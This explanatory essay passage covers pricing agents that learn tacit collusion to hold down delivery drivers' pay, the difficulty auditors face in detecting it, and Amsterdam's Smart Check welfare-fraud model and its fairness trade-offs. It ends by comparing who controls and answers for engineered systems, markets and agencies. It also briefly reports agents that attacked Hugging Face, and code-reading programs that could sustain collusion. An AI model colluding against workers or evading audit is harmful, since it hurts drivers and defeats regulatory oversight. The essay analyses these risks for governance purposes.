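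The delivery firm's agent could do the same thing to drivers' pay. In a simple example, two firms hire all the drivers, and each firm earns £80 per route before paying the driver. A hundred drivers each take one route a day from whichever firm offers more, and they divide evenly if the offers match. Each firm's agent has learned to offer £50 as long as the other does, but to offer £75 for three days if the other offers more. At £50, each firm makes 50 × £30 = £1,500 a day, or £6,000 in four days. If one agent offers £51, its firm hires every driver and makes £2,900 that day. Both firms then pay £75 for three days and make £250 a day each, so the higher bid earns the firm £3,650 over the four days instead of £6,000.

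An auditor who tests one of these agents against a rival that always pays £75 will see it offer £75. She will find no messages to the other firm and no instruction to hold pay down. She will see drivers earning £50 only when she runs both agents together. She could then make one agent raise its offer and watch how the other responds, as Calvano and colleagues did, but she would need both firms' software. With ten firms, she would have 45 pairs to test and 1,013 groups of two or more, and any firm could update its agent the following week.

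A regulator can watch the market's prices instead, but fuel costs or a driver shortage may also explain a change in them. If it finds that agents are keeping pay down, it may have no one to prosecute, because competition law in the United States and Europe is aimed mainly at agreements and other deliberate coordination between firms, and these two firms may never have coordinated. Enforced rules can help, as they did in the simulated Cournot market, but the enforcer there could see every seller's decisions.

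### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had much more control over Smart Check, its model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose the objective, held the data and could stop the model at any time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model's history, based on an investigation by three news organisations.

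An unnecessary investigation can delay money that people badly need, and the city found nothing wrong in more than half of its investigations. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and identify faulty applications more accurately than caseworkers did. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, using a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity.

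The designers still had to specify fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
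| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share who needed no investigation among those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally.

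No adjustment could have satisfied every measure. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 40 faulty applications in the first group and 60 in the second. A model catches 70% of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. In the first group it flags 28 faulty and 12 sound applications, so 30% of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 42 faulty and 8 sound applications, so 16% are mistakes. Applicants with sound applications are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in the first. A city has to choose between these standards, and the choice can't be settled by mathematics alone.

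The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but still opposed the project as a whole. It argued in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and its elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

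When the city ran the first version of the model on past applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The city then reweighted the past cases from each group and retrained the model. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

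The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications and contradicted most of these results. Smart Check increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

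Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the extra investigations. Over half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people unless its designers raise the score needed to flag someone. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it could have been chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, for example, a model that treated both alike would still produce a gap as large as 80 men and 98 women wrongly flagged about 15% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another year to test and improve the model.

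Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Amsterdam pilot in November 2023. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The decision protected applicants from a model that had failed its own standard, but returned them to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The pilot supports her view, since a developer who had stopped at the earlier tests would have declared the model fair.

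Outsiders learned far more about Smart Check than they usually learn about a company's model. The city answered a public records request with code, documents and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' files, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Published accounts also differ on basic facts about the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August and says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

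Public documents can also be out of date. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a pilot from April to July. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use, but it still claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

### Three kinds of system compared

The cases differ most in who has authority over the whole system. The table compares them with an engineered system such as the delivery firm's own software.

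| Question | Engineered system | Market | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The organisation that builds it | Nobody sets one for the whole; each participant has its own | Lawmakers and officials, often amid public disagreement |
| Who can see the whole state? | The builder, if it keeps good logs and has access to every component | Nobody at the time; regulators can later combine the records they are entitled to | The agency sees its own files, but not everything that matters in applicants' lives |
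| Can anyone copy and rerun it? | Yes for the software, but not for the people it deals with | No, only a simplified simulation | Yes for a model, but not for applicants and staff |
| Do participants react to rules? | Ordinary code does not; AI models and users may | Yes, often within seconds and for profit | Yes; applicants may change what they report, and staff may trust a score too much |
| Who can stop it? | The builder, if its controls work | An exchange or regulator can halt the part it controls | Officials or a court, though people still need a decision on their benefits |
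| Who answers for harm? | Usually the builder or the user, under contracts and the law | An offender who broke a rule; perhaps nobody if the harm arose from lawful actions together | The agency and its political leaders, through appeals, courts and elections |

Agents can blur these categories even when they all have one owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, which could switch them off, but they had organised themselves much as a separate population might. Conversely, agents with different owners can make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. Hadfield and Koh point out that shopping agents' mistakes have little effect on prices if each buyer is small, the mistakes are independent, and they cancel out on average. If 1,000 agents each misjudge a product's value by about £5, independently and in either direction, their average error will be about 16p.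 If they all run on one model that overvalues it by £5, their average error will be the full £5, and the model's developer will have influenced the market without setting any price.

Hadfield and Koh also describe agents that can read one another's code before they act. In a model by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each of two programs cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, so both can safely cooperate even if they meet just once. Readable code would help an auditor, but it could also help two delivery firms keep drivers' pay at £50 without having to threaten each other with a three-day bidding war.

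Rules written for one owner's product may miss the effects of many systems interacting. Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, objects that European and American rules deal mostly with particular products and uses, and the named people responsible for them, rather than with these interactions. Her objection is strongest when harm occurs even though every firm complies. It applies less to harms that a firm could have found by testing its own product. She proposes no specific alternative.

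In the delivery market, the operator is better placed than any firm to fill this gap. It could keep one record of all offers and pause bidding for five minutes whenever the average price rises by 50% within ten minutes. But if drivers could also find work through a rival marketplace, neither the record nor the pause would cover bidding there.
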